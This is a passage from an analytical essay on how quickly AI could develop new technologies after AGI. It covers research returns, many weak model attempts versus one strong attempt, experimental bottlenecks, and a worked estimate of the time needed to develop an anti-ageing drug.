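|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times |
| 90% | 370 times |
| 99% | 130,000 times |

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of tasks, research is limited by the work that humans still have to do. Making AI capable of more tasks without making it more efficient doesn't help for long either, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. If a company has a thousand human researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of ten thousand more, it can do at most 11 times as much research as the humans alone, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks.

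Tadepalli shows that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself only if efficiency and capability both have returns above 1. These returns work like r, the returns to research in the standard model. The central estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research labour at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Given the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling then automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do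 before.

Tadepalli excludes the growth in the time horizon that comes from more computing power, which is about half of the total, and gets capability returns of 3.45, meaning that each doubling of the total research done so far raises the human bottleneck about 11-fold. This is far more than the twofold rise that sustained acceleration requires.

Task length seems a questionable measure of difficulty for the example that motivated the model. Choosing a research direction might take Radford only an afternoon, but that doesn't make it easy for a first-year student. If the hard part of research consists of short decisions that need excellent judgement, time horizons would make AI look more capable than it is.

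Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates. AI progress accelerated by itself in 49% of them. Efficiency was high enough in 56% and capability in 85%, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The published estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold, and that disagreement accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

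The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, and leaves out the chips that experiments need. It covers only AI research, so its results don't carry over to drugs or spacecraft. It also assumes that quantity can make up for quality within each task, so once AI can choose research directions at all, enough mediocre choices are worth one excellent choice. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and says that the model therefore excludes an explosion driven by research taste better than any human's. The model is a good account of why copies can't supply a missing ability, but it can't be used to estimate how much a superhuman researcher would add.

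### How many weak attempts equal a strong one?

Anyone can test part of this directly by running a weak AI model many times and comparing the results with one run of a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) made this comparison on tasks such as repairing software and configuring computer systems. The weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small enough to run on a consumer device. The stronger one, GLM-5.2, is among the best models released for anyone to run. An automatic test checked whether each attempt had succeeded.

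| Method | Success on the easier set of tasks | Success on the harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Weak model, 32 attempts, weak model picks one | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Weak model, 32 attempts, strong model picks one | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Weak model, 32 attempts, at least one succeeds | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| Strong model, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

On the easier tasks, 32 attempts by a weak model beat one attempt by a strong model if an automatic test picks out a success. If the weak model has to choose among its own attempts, the result is much worse than one attempt by the strong model. On one task, the weak model succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. The strong model picked the correct one from the same 32 attempts.

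On the harder tasks, 32 weak attempts fell short of the strong model's single attempt, even with a perfect judge. A second small model, Tmax-9B, did better and almost matched the strong model's single attempt, at 61.8%. So the number of weak attempts needed to match a strong one depends on how difficult the work is and who recognises success. It also varies from task to task. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times out of 32.

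*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when repeated attempts help. If each independent attempt has some chance of solving a problem, one will eventually succeed. Extra attempts don't help with what the paper calls blind spots, which are problems the model has zero chance of solving. If a fifth are blind spots, the model can never solve more than 80% of the problems, however often it tries.

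Someone also has to recognise the right answer, and many votes can make up for a judge who is only slightly better than chance. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 55% of the time. With r independent votes, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most e^(−2r × 0.05²), so about 920 votes reduce it to 1% or less. But this works only if the votes are independent, and the votes of identical copies may not be.

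Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 67.0% of a set of software bugs in one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one worked for 79.0% of the bugs, and their method of choosing between attempts picked a working fix for 76.4%. For another model, the judge that chose between attempts captured 24% of the possible gain, and 40% when it was given more information about the program rather than more attempts.

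A better method can also beat more attempts. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compares a new system for answering research questions with an existing one called SLEUTH, on 150 questions. The new system answered 73.3% correctly. SLEUTH reached 64.7% when its answers were chosen by a vote across eight runs, which together used slightly more computing power than the new system. If a question counted as correct whenever at least one of the eight runs got it right, SLEUTH would have reached 70.0%. The new system's lead over that score is five questions, which could be chance, but SLEUTH's voting score had stopped improving after seven runs.

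These are short tasks with known answers. Open problems in mathematics are closer to research, and a computer can check a finished proof, so recognising success is no longer an obstacle. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems selected from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two, and the other four solved none.

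A model with the same chance of success as Astra on every problem would still solve none of the 68 about one time in eight. Solving none is therefore only weak evidence that any one of the other models is worse than Astra, but it is unlikely that all four were as good and unlucky. But one attempt per problem doesn't show what a thousand would achieve. The number of problems solved across all attempts, not just the scored runs, had reached five in September. By 29 October it was 17, according to Epoch AI (2026), whose count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

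Part of what looks like superior ability may come from asking the right question. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that two older models later proved one of Astra's results, about the existence of mathematical objects called nonsofic groups, in an ordinary chat window once people knew to ask. But knowing that the problem could be solved had already removed much of the difficulty. Before Astra's success, nobody could tell this question from thousands of others that the older models would have failed to answer.

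The evidence is thinner for AI research itself. Anthropic gives its models the task of making a piece of training code run faster, and the speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times between model generations. That is a large difference in quality, but it doesn't show whether a thousand runs of the older model, each building on the best result so far, would have reached 52. A model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, which Iyer describes, suggests they would not. In that model, an AI agent is like a robot that can pick only the apples within its reach. In March 2026 an agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth roughly a week of professional labour, but a second run did not produce another week's worth because the easy improvements had already been found.

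Many weak attempts can therefore replace a strong one when the weak researcher has some chance of success and a quick test can identify the attempts that succeed. A drug candidate that needs an eighteen-month trial can't be tested quickly. For technologies like that, a researcher who proposes the right candidate early is worth far more than one would expect from the software results.

### What insight can't supply

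A better researcher learns more from each experiment, but still needs evidence that nobody has collected. Suppose a thousand explanations fit everything known about a disease, and each experiment has a yes-or-no result. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A better researcher halves the list with each experiment, as in the earlier search for a safe dose, and needs about ten.

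No researcher can reliably find the answer with nine yes-or-no experiments, because nine such results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Experiments with more detailed results lower the minimum. If each experiment had 32 possible results, two would be enough, since 32 × 32 is 1,024. Insight can therefore reduce 500 experiments to ten or even two, but not to zero.

The exception is when existing evidence rules out most of the thousand explanations and nobody has noticed. The person who has read the whole internet would then have an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how much unnoticed evidence the scientific literature contains, and nobody has a good estimate of this.

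AlphaFold found regularities that biologists had missed in data they already had. But its developers trained it on experimentally measured protein structures. According to Iyer, scientists had spent fifty years collecting about 170,000 of these by 2020. A cleverer algorithm in 1980 would have had far fewer structures to learn from.

Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit, because small errors in measurement grow quickly. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A better theory of the weather doesn't change this, because the missing information is about the present state of the air.

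*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, gives weather and novel organisms as examples of systems that computers can't simulate accurately over long periods. It also lists chemical reaction rates and the time it takes to move heavy objects as physical limits on testing new ideas.

Perfect prediction is often unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues point out that no computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games, but programs that approximate perfect play are still extremely good. Similarly, engineers can't predict the exact movement of turbulent air, but they build aircraft that fly through it safely. A limit on prediction delays a technology only if every workable design depends on that prediction.

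The most far-reaching proposed limit is Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction barrier". Today's AI models learn mainly from concepts that people have put into words. Lerchner hypothesizes that such models can recombine those concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observations.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text includes only science from before Newton. They find it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity or quantum mechanics without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If they are right, AI would have to develop new concepts through experiments and observation, and progress in fundamental science could slow to the pace of those experiments.

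The comparison seems unfair to the model, because a single scholar from 1600 could not have worked out general relativity either. That took generations of people who could build telescopes, run experiments and teach one another. A fair test would let many AI researchers do the same. Lerchner also bases the hypothesis on the claim that only a being that has experiences can discover new concepts, which philosophers dispute.

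AI solutions to open mathematical problems don't show whether AI can form new scientific concepts, because many of them may need only new combinations of existing concepts. But an AI that could never form a new concept would struggle to do nearly all the cognitive work of human experts, since some experts do form them. So the barrier is probably a better reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon than to expect slow progress after it. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question, and suggest that large groups of AI systems might go far beyond human abilities even if each system stayed near the human level.

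### How much trial and error can intelligence replace?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described how a very intelligent AI might build molecular machinery with almost no experiments. It would email DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order and persuade someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins would form a tiny factory, which could then build the intended machinery. In the formula, this is close to a single round with a short wait.

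*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply, objects that the plan leaves out trial and error. It accepts that people sometimes build things very quickly, such as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine or a jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days. But both projects relied on decades of earlier work. Fundamentally new technologies have taken much longer. It took 36 years to get from the first synthetic mRNA to the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 40 to get from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb. The post concludes that AI would need thirty years or more to develop a new kind of engineering, however intelligent it was.

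The examples don't support such a specific figure. Several cover the time until mass production, and by the post's own account the Wright brothers needed only four years to build their first successful aircraft. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so the bomb took less than seven years from the discovery that made it possible. In the other decades, few people or none were working on the problem. The history is good evidence that people needed many trials to invent new things, but it doesn't show how many of those trials a better researcher would have skipped.

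The post also argues that simulation is unlikely to replace experiments, because a computer would have to simulate the physical system both accurately and efficiently. It notes that AlphaFold gave only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that bind to them, and it predicts that AI would need decades of laboratory work to fill such gaps. AlphaFold 3, released two years after the post, can predict many of those combinations. This suggests that guesses about which steps need decades of experiments can go out of date quickly. It doesn't make Yudkowsky's plan workable, since predicting a structure is much easier than designing a factory.

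Another reply to arguments from slow experiments is that inventors choose methods that suit their own timescale. Evolution took millions of years to produce flying animals. Human engineers ignored methods that slow and looked for ones that would work within their lifetimes. Within a thousand years, they had built an aircraft 50,000 times heavier than the largest bird, which would have seemed impossible to anyone who took evolution's pace as the natural pace of invention. An AI that thinks very quickly might likewise look for an alternative to a year-long experiment.

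A smarter researcher might run more rounds of experiments instead of fewer. Ten year-long experiments, run one after another, require ten years of waiting, but a thousand hour-long experiments require only about six weeks. A human team would hesitate to choose the thousand because planning each one takes time. An AI that could plan an experiment in minutes might prefer them.

The comparison was a reply to Newman's argument about Amdahl's law. Newman answered that the comparison assumes abilities AI would have only at the end of the process. Today's systems are not good at working around their own weaknesses, and training a leading model involves much more than discovering better algorithms. The person who made the comparison conceded that AI researchers might test their ideas on small, quick models but still need one or two large training runs to combine them.

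The comparison with evolution convincingly shows that a fast method may exist even when the known method is slow, but not that one always does. We notice aircraft because people found a way to build them, and we have no list of the technologies for which people looked for a way and found none.

An AI might use quick tests on cells and records of how millions of people have aged to design a drug that adds twenty years to human life. Confirming the full effect would still mean waiting for people to live the extra years, unless an earlier sign, such as a chemical in the blood, reliably predicted it. The first working version could therefore exist decades before anyone knew for certain that it worked.

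## How to set upper and lower bounds on development time

The time needed to develop a drug that slows human ageing depends on when the drug counts as developed. If it counts when a chemist first makes it, the development time could be zero, because such a drug may already be on sale for another purpose. If a trial must first show that the drug slows ageing, development will take years.

JS Denain and Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay that split Cotra's claim in two, propose making estimates for one technology at a time, in three steps:

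1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast and how able they are, and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

The proposal appeared in a newsletter for informal opinions, which Epoch AI says are the writers' own.

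Their example for the first step is a self-copying interstellar probe, defined as a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. A probe that needs spare parts from Earth would not count. For the second step, one option is to assume an AI that could replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100 chip. A forecaster can then change one assumption at a time. If making the AI think a hundred times faster barely changes the estimated development time, disagreements about AI's thinking speed matter little for that technology.

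The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out a detailed design for something nobody can build yet. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for interstellar probes, starting from a design published in the 1980s, and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within decades. Denain and Ho want studies like this to include explicit assumptions about AI. The only public example they can think of is Damon Binder's estimate for solar power after AGI.

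Economists more often describe AI's effect in terms of economic growth, which doesn't show how long a particular technology would take to develop. Denain and Ho ask whether people would have reached the stars, or be able to upload their brains, if AGI raised world output a hundredfold. Nobody can tell from the total, because the increase could consist of robots and houses, with no nanotechnology. Measured growth could even fall as technology improved, because real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. If factories made almost everything nearly free, most spending would go on the few things that had not improved.

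### An upper bound from human-level AI

An upper bound is a time within which researchers could develop a technology under stated assumptions. Denain and Ho suggest finding one by imagining a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. Nobody has to guess what a superintelligence would think of, because it could follow the weaker AIs' plan.

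The argument holds if several premises are true. One is that the smarter AIs have the same equipment. A plan might take four years with ten thousand automated laboratories. If AI improves so quickly that superintelligence arrives before anyone has built them, the four years can't start until the laboratories are ready.

The smarter AIs also need enough computing power. If each one used a thousand times as many chips as a human-level AI, the chips that could run a billion human-level AIs would run only a million smarter ones. This is probably not a serious problem unless the developer wants the chips for something else, since it could go back to the older model and follow the plan as written.

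Permission could be a bigger problem. A government might let a familiar, well-tested AI order chemicals and run laboratories, but not a more capable one, because nobody trusted it yet. The weaker AI would then finish first. The same could happen if the smarter AI were less willing to do what people asked.

The plan must also account for the limits on parallel work by listing the rounds of experiments that have to happen in sequence and how long each one lasts. If there are four rounds of ten months each, the upper bound can't be less than 40 months, even if dividing a million person-years of work among a billion AIs gives each only about nine hours of work.

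The hardest premise to satisfy is that the plan works. If somebody already had a complete and correct plan for molecular nanotechnology, much of the research would be done. For most technologies that look generations away, we can at best describe several possible routes, allow time for some of them to fail, and estimate the chance that at least one succeeds. This gives a time within which the AIs would probably finish, which is useful even though it isn't guaranteed.

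We learn much less if we fail to find a fast plan. Even if a billion human-level AIs probably could not build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones might. Denain and Ho think this result would still be useful, because people could then argue about which particular ability would let smarter AIs succeed.

### A lower bound from the critical path

A lower bound on development time is a duration that no developer could beat. To find one, a forecaster lists the steps, gives each the shortest duration it could have, and adds these durations along the critical path. In the formula T = n(h/s + w), this means setting the thinking time, h/s, to zero, which leaves n × w. A project that needs at least three rounds, each with at least four months of waiting, takes at least a year.

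A lower bound has to use the shortest possible duration for each step. If animal studies usually take a year but could take two months, the right figure is two months. Forecasters who use typical durations are instead estimating how long the work would take under present habits.

The lower bound covers only the routes the forecaster has listed, so it can be too high even if every listed duration is correct. Discovering a new route can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. Suppose a forecaster knows of two routes to a technology, one that takes at least ten years and one that takes at least fourteen. The lower bound is ten years. If a smarter researcher finds a third route that takes two years, the bound was eight years too high.

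Some lower bounds apply however a technology is developed. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so sending a probe there and receiving its first report would take at least about eight and a half years. Greater insight would not shorten that time unless our physics is wrong. But if a developer defined the technology as a working probe, they could test one among the asteroids, and this minimum would no longer apply.

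Most of the waits that hold up research depend on present tools rather than the laws of physics. A training run that takes three months on today's chips would take less on faster ones. Biological waits are in between. No law of physics sets the time a mouse takes to grow old, but researchers who made it age faster would no longer be studying normal ageing.

A lower bound on development time based only on the laws of physics would hold even for a superintelligence, but for many technologies it would be hours or days, which is too short to be of much use. A lower bound based on present tools is long enough to be informative, but better tools could make development faster than it allows. The second kind seems more useful, as long as the forecaster states which tools it assumes.

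### Wartime production as the slow end

One proposal avoids listing steps altogether. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated that converted car factories might allow production to reach a billion robots within five years, though he added that it could take much longer. In the online discussion of Todd's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, suggested how to set a range for a world with superintelligence. The slow end would be the pace of human efforts such as industrial mobilisation in the Second World War, adjusted upwards by perhaps five times. The fast end would be Yudkowsky's nanotechnology from a beaker, or something similarly fast, with the laws of physics and biology as the point of comparison. (Kokotajlo calls the slow end the lower bound because he is bounding speed. As a bound on time, it is the upper one.)

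He guesses that robot production could rise from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years if people treated robots as the key to winning a war. With superintelligence in charge and governments waiving their usual rules, he guesses it would take about one year.

His own wartime evidence suggests slower growth. He estimates that production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase. After the first tenfold rise, the remaining 10,000-fold increase would take more than thirteen doublings, so the whole increase would take about fifteen years. With superintelligence, dividing by five gives three years instead of one. Todd similarly replied that tenfold growth every year for five years is more than the war effort achieved.

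The factor of five is also a guess, though Todd found it plausible. *The industrial explosion* reaches a similar figure, about six, by estimating that AI direction would make manual workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as effective, before counting any increase in the number of workers. This is also a rough guess, so it adds little support to the factor of five.

A more basic problem with applying the proposal to development time is that wartime factories mostly made things engineers already knew how to make. Wartime invention would be a better comparison, but its record is mixed. The United States had an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, while Germany's wartime programme never came close to one. Mobilisation gives a good upper bound only when the technology's design is known and the country actually mobilises. *How Fast Could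 Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) combines past cases with factory construction times and component supply, so it at least doesn't depend on one war.

Nobody can rule out the fast end of the range. But a range from the time one beaker experiment takes to the time a sped-up war effort takes is so wide that it would fit nearly any forecast. Listing the steps needed to develop a single technology gives more information.

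### A treatment that slows human ageing

Ageing research is a good case to work through, because its slow steps have published durations.

Suppose the technology is a drug that, in a randomised trial, reduces the rate at which older people develop a group of age-related diseases by a fifth. Suppose also that there are a million AIs as good as the best human biologists, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. They have today's laboratories, as much money as they can use, and regulators who answer every application the same day. Choosing the drugs and planning the studies then takes days or weeks, which is short enough to ignore here.

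The usual first step is to test whether a drug makes mice live longer. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) says that such a study takes three to four years because researchers have to wait until nearly all the mice have died.

The next step is the first safety tests in people. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from its first volunteer to its large trial in a little over four months. A drug that healthy people would take for decades should probably be tested for longer, so four months is the lower bound for this step, and a year is an assumed upper bound.

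The last step is the trial itself, and the best-known design is TAME, a planned test of the diabetes drug metformin. According to *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* (Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues, 2025), TAME would need to follow 3,000 people for five years to detect a 20% reduction in a group of outcomes that includes heart failure, stroke, dementia, most cancers and death. A more recent review, *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, gives the planned length as six years.

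A reliable early marker of ageing would shorten two of these steps. Austad and colleagues describe mouse studies in which treatment starts at four months of age and researchers measure the marker at twelve months, when the mice are still healthy. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has started a programme called PROSPR that aims to shorten human trials from decades to one to three years. It is unclear whether trials could be much shorter than that. *The proBNPage reduction (PBAR) trial*, a small test of a method based on a blood protein linked to heart strain, concluded that two years were necessary for significant results.

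| Step | Without an early marker | With a reliable early marker |
|---|---|---|
| Test in mice | 3 to 4 years | 1 year |
| First safety tests in people | 4 months to 1 year | 4 months to 1 year |
| Trial in older people | 5 to 6 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Total | 8.3 to 11 years | 2.3 to 5 years |

The shorter totals are lower bounds for this route, and the longer ones are upper bounds if the drug works. A marker shortens the lower bound by six years. Four of those years come from the human trial, so that is the step to examine first. So far, the AIs' intelligence has changed the table only by removing the thinking time.

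The upper bound assumes that at least one drug in the first batch works in people, which is a large assumption. Austad and colleagues count fourteen drugs or combinations that have lengthened the lives of mice in the main American testing programme. But fewer than 20% of the drugs experts suggested to the programme worked, and no drug is known to slow ageing in people. AIs could test hundreds of candidates at once, so they would probably find more drugs that work in mice, but these might also fail in people. If the whole first batch failed and the researchers had to start again, the upper bound would rise from 11 years to 22.

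### Does a reliable marker exist?

Most measures of ageing estimate how old a body seems, for example from chemical changes to its DNA. Austad and colleagues compare them to a car's odometer, which gives the distance travelled. To find out how fast someone is ageing, researchers have to take two readings several years apart. They want a speedometer, a single measurement that differs between animals ageing slowly and animals ageing normally. They have twelve candidates in mice, though most of the evidence comes from one laboratory group.

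For people, they suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy adults aged about 55 or 60, and again ten years later. Researchers could then look for markers, which are substances in the first sample that predicted how fast each person aged afterwards. If AIs began this study on the day AGI arrived, the total time would be at least 12.3 years, which is longer than testing the drug without a marker would take.

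Researchers may be able to avoid the ten-year wait by looking for markers in health records and measurements already collected over many years, as PROSPR plans to do. The Buck Institute's *THRIVE* describes one PROSPR team that wants to use such data to build a score that predicts death, illness and loss of function up to twenty years ahead. A million AI biologists should be very good at this sort of work.

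But a marker that predicts disease can't necessarily stand in for it in a trial. Cummings and Kritchevsky explain in *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* (2022) that a treatment's effect on the marker has to predict its effect on health. High blood sugar over several months, measured by a test called HbA1c, predicts heart disease. Yet when doctors in one large trial treated diabetics intensively to lower their HbA1c, heart disease became more common. In another trial, a drug increased lean body mass, which people usually associate with strength, but did not make patients stronger.

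Bone density is an example of a good marker. Researchers ran many trials, each typically following 5,000 to 10,000 women for three to five years. Comparing these trials showed that the increase in hip bone density accounted for about 73% of the variation in how much the treatments reduced hip fractures. Once regulators accept the marker, a trial of a new drug might need to follow only a few hundred people for two years.

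So the slow trials came first, and Kritchevsky and colleagues think ageing will be similar. They think a marker is unlikely to be accepted until a randomised trial has shown that some treatment has a clinical benefit. A very good understanding of how ageing works might persuade scientists to accept one earlier, but they would struggle to know that they weren't repeating the mistake with HbA1c. The column without a marker is therefore probably the better guide for the first treatment, and a marker would mainly help with the second and third.

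### Routes missing from the table

The lower bound of 8.3 years is less solid than it looks, because people have already thought of ways around it.

Many of the drugs that lengthen the lives of mice still work when treatment starts at 16 to 20 months of age. A laboratory that already had 20-month-old mice could use them to shorten the three-year study to about 16 months. For a drug that doctors already prescribe, such as metformin, researchers could start the human trial at once and run the mouse study alongside it. The mouse study would then add nothing to the total time, and the bound would fall to five years.

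The human trial could also be shorter if it enrolled more people. Following 3,000 people for five years gives 15,000 person-years of observation, and so does following 7,500 people for two years. *The goal of geroscience is life extension* repeats a 2009 proposal to test drugs in patients who already have one disease of old age and see whether they develop fewer of the others. With a large enough group, the result could come "in a couple of years". That would reduce the lower bound to about two years, even without a marker.

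The larger trial works only if the drug acts quickly. Cummings and Kritchevsky point out that some diseases develop for years before anyone notices them, so even a successful treatment may take years to show a benefit. If a drug started to prevent disease only in its third year of use, a two-year trial of a million people would find no benefit. The five years in the table are therefore due partly to budgets and partly to biology, and nobody knows how much is due to each.

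A reasonable lower bound is about two years for a known drug that acts fast, five for a known drug that acts slowly, and eight for a new drug tested in the usual order. A smarter researcher might still find something better.

### Replacing single values with ranges

The table gets its extremes by adding the short durations together and the long durations together. A forecaster needs probabilities to say how likely each total is, and these are easy to combine wrongly.

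Suppose each of the three steps has a one-in-ten chance of finishing in its shortest time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three do so is one in a thousand. But a drug that acts unusually quickly could shorten both the mouse study and the human trial, and might also be easier to test for safety. If a single cause governed all three steps, the chance of the shortest total would be one in ten. The same applies to the longest total. A forecaster who samples each duration independently will therefore greatly underestimate the chance of both extremes.

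The error can be even larger for the chance of success. Suppose twenty drugs that work in mice go into human trials together, and each has a 10% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one drug works. If the batch fails, a second batch of twenty has the same chance.

Now suppose that the drugs' chances all depend on whether drugs that slow ageing in mice also do so in people. There is a 50% chance that they often do, in which case each drug has a 20% chance of working, and a 50% chance that they never do. Each drug still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the twenty works falls from 88% to 49%. If all twenty fail, the most likely explanation is that mice are a poor guide, and a second batch has only about a 1% chance of success. The upper bound of 22 years for two batches would therefore be nearly useless.

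The remedy is to start with the factors that affect how long several of the steps take. For the ageing drug, these include how soon it takes effect, whether results in mice carry over to people, and whether a reliable marker exists. The forecaster uses a computer to pick a value for each factor, then pick durations that fit those values, and repeat this several thousand times. The guesses about these factors may still be bad, but other people can see and dispute them.

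An average development time can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. If there is a 30% chance of a reliable marker, the midpoints of the ranges in the table give an average of a little under eight years. That falls between the longest time with a marker and the shortest time without one, so it is outside both ranges. It would be better to give the two ranges and the 30% chance.

### The record of exploratory engineering

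People have been trying to work out the design of future technologies for more than a century, and some of them were impressively right.

In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds necessary for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He used an equation that still bears his name:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

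A low orbit requires a speed of about 8 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to start about six times as heavy as it finishes, ignoring gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder gives roughly 1 kilometre a second, so the rocket would have to start about 3,000 times as heavy as it finishes. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels would work and that solid fuels like gunpowder would not.

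He was right about gunpowder, but chemists later made much better solid fuels, and in 1961 an American rocket that burned only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. His positive claim has held up better than his negative one, as we should expect if a new method can disprove a lower bound but can't stop a working design from working.

Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they were in use. He proposed that three of them, in fixed positions above the equator, would relay radio and television to nearly the whole world. He imagined large stations with crews, but the real satellites were small and unattended, which made them much easier to launch.

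Denain and Ho defend their proposal with two cases, and admit that they selected these cases. They say the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts, though they also think futurists' general record is not so bad.

Failed forecasts are easy to find. In 1974, the physicist Gerard O'Neill published designs for cities in orbit and estimated that the first, for 10,000 people, could be ready by 1988. K. Eric Drexler, whose books popularized molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s and 1990s, projected it would arrive in about thirty years, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler yet.

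*Did Drexler have a mechanism for his 30 year projection?*, a comment in an online discussion, argues that such a forecast needs a series of steps that institutions could simply carry out. In its example for AGI, the steps are to build a large set of automatically graded tasks, test candidate systems on it, and continue until one does better than the average person. For nanotechnology, somebody would first have to develop molecular gears, motors, sensors and conveyor belts, and there is no similar procedure for doing so. Asking for such steps is reasonable, but we can estimate a date from them only if we also know how long each one takes.

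Nobody has shown that O'Neill's cities or Drexler's assemblers are impossible, but the dates predicted for them were wrong. Tsiolkovsky's equation gave no date. Denain and Ho argue that their task is easier than ordinary forecasting because they only have to find a plausible path, given enough resources. That is true of the design, but the third step of their procedure also involves estimating how long the work would take, and the historical record offers much less support for that. A handful of famous cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest trusting a claim that something is possible more than the date that comes with it.

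### What people would allow

The ageing example assumed unlimited money and regulators who answer the same day. Neither is realistic, and this can add a lot to development time. The TAME trial has been designed, and metformin, the drug it would test, has been in use for decades, but the trial has not started, mainly for lack of money. Funding from one rich donor could remove that delay, whereas advances in biology would not.

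Regulators have no established way to approve a drug for ageing itself. *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials* suggests that the TAME trial could be the first to change this, by leading regulators to treat ageing, or having several diseases at once, as something a drug can be approved for. Regulators also have some choice over what evidence to accept. A group of experts convened by ARPA-H has written recommendations for the US regulator on measuring people's overall physical and mental capacity as they age. If the regulator accepted such a measure in place of diseases and deaths, TAME might take three years instead of five, without any new discovery. Patients would then bear the risk that the measure turned out to be misleading, as HbA1c did.

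It is therefore better to estimate the technical time first and then add such delays separately, with their own probabilities. A two-year approval process for the human trial adds no time if the company can apply while the mouse study is running, but adds two years if the company must wait for the results.

The first working version of a technology needs permission in only one place. A company that can't run its trial in one country may be able to run it in another, so the strictest regulator doesn't determine how long development takes unless other countries follow its rules. Wide use depends on more regulators, because most people will wait for their own government's approval.

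Governments may also choose to go slowly. One participant in the discussion of robot production expects this if only a few governments control AGI, and thinks it would probably be wise. An engineering estimate can't include such a decision, and if the decision is a lasting ban, there is no upper bound. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but there is still no confirmed human clone, and the main reason is probably that most people think there shouldn't be one.

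## Estimates for particular technologies

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of how long a particular technology would take to invent after AGI. Most of the available figures estimate how quickly an automated economy could make more of something that already exists or is assumed to have been invented. That speed still affects development time, because a research plan that needs a thousand times as many laboratories as exist today cannot be carried out in full until the number of laboratories has doubled about ten times.

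### An economy that copies itself

Damon Binder, of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of this kind. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can do all human work, including physical work through robots, but that no other technology improves. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year.

He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables that give the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Today a country can't manufacture more workers, so extra factories would have no one to run them. If robots did the work, the economy could make everything it needed for growth, and the tables show how fast it could copy itself.

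In an imaginary economy with a single industry, each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 70 cents' worth of machines, of which 7 cents' worth wear out each year. That leaves 43 cents for additional machines. The stock of machines therefore grows at 43/70, or 61%, a year. If it grows continuously at that rate, it doubles in 1.1 years.

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same for 398 industries at once. The fastest possible growth rate, g, and the mixture of industries that achieves it, x, satisfy

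x = Ax + Dx + gKx

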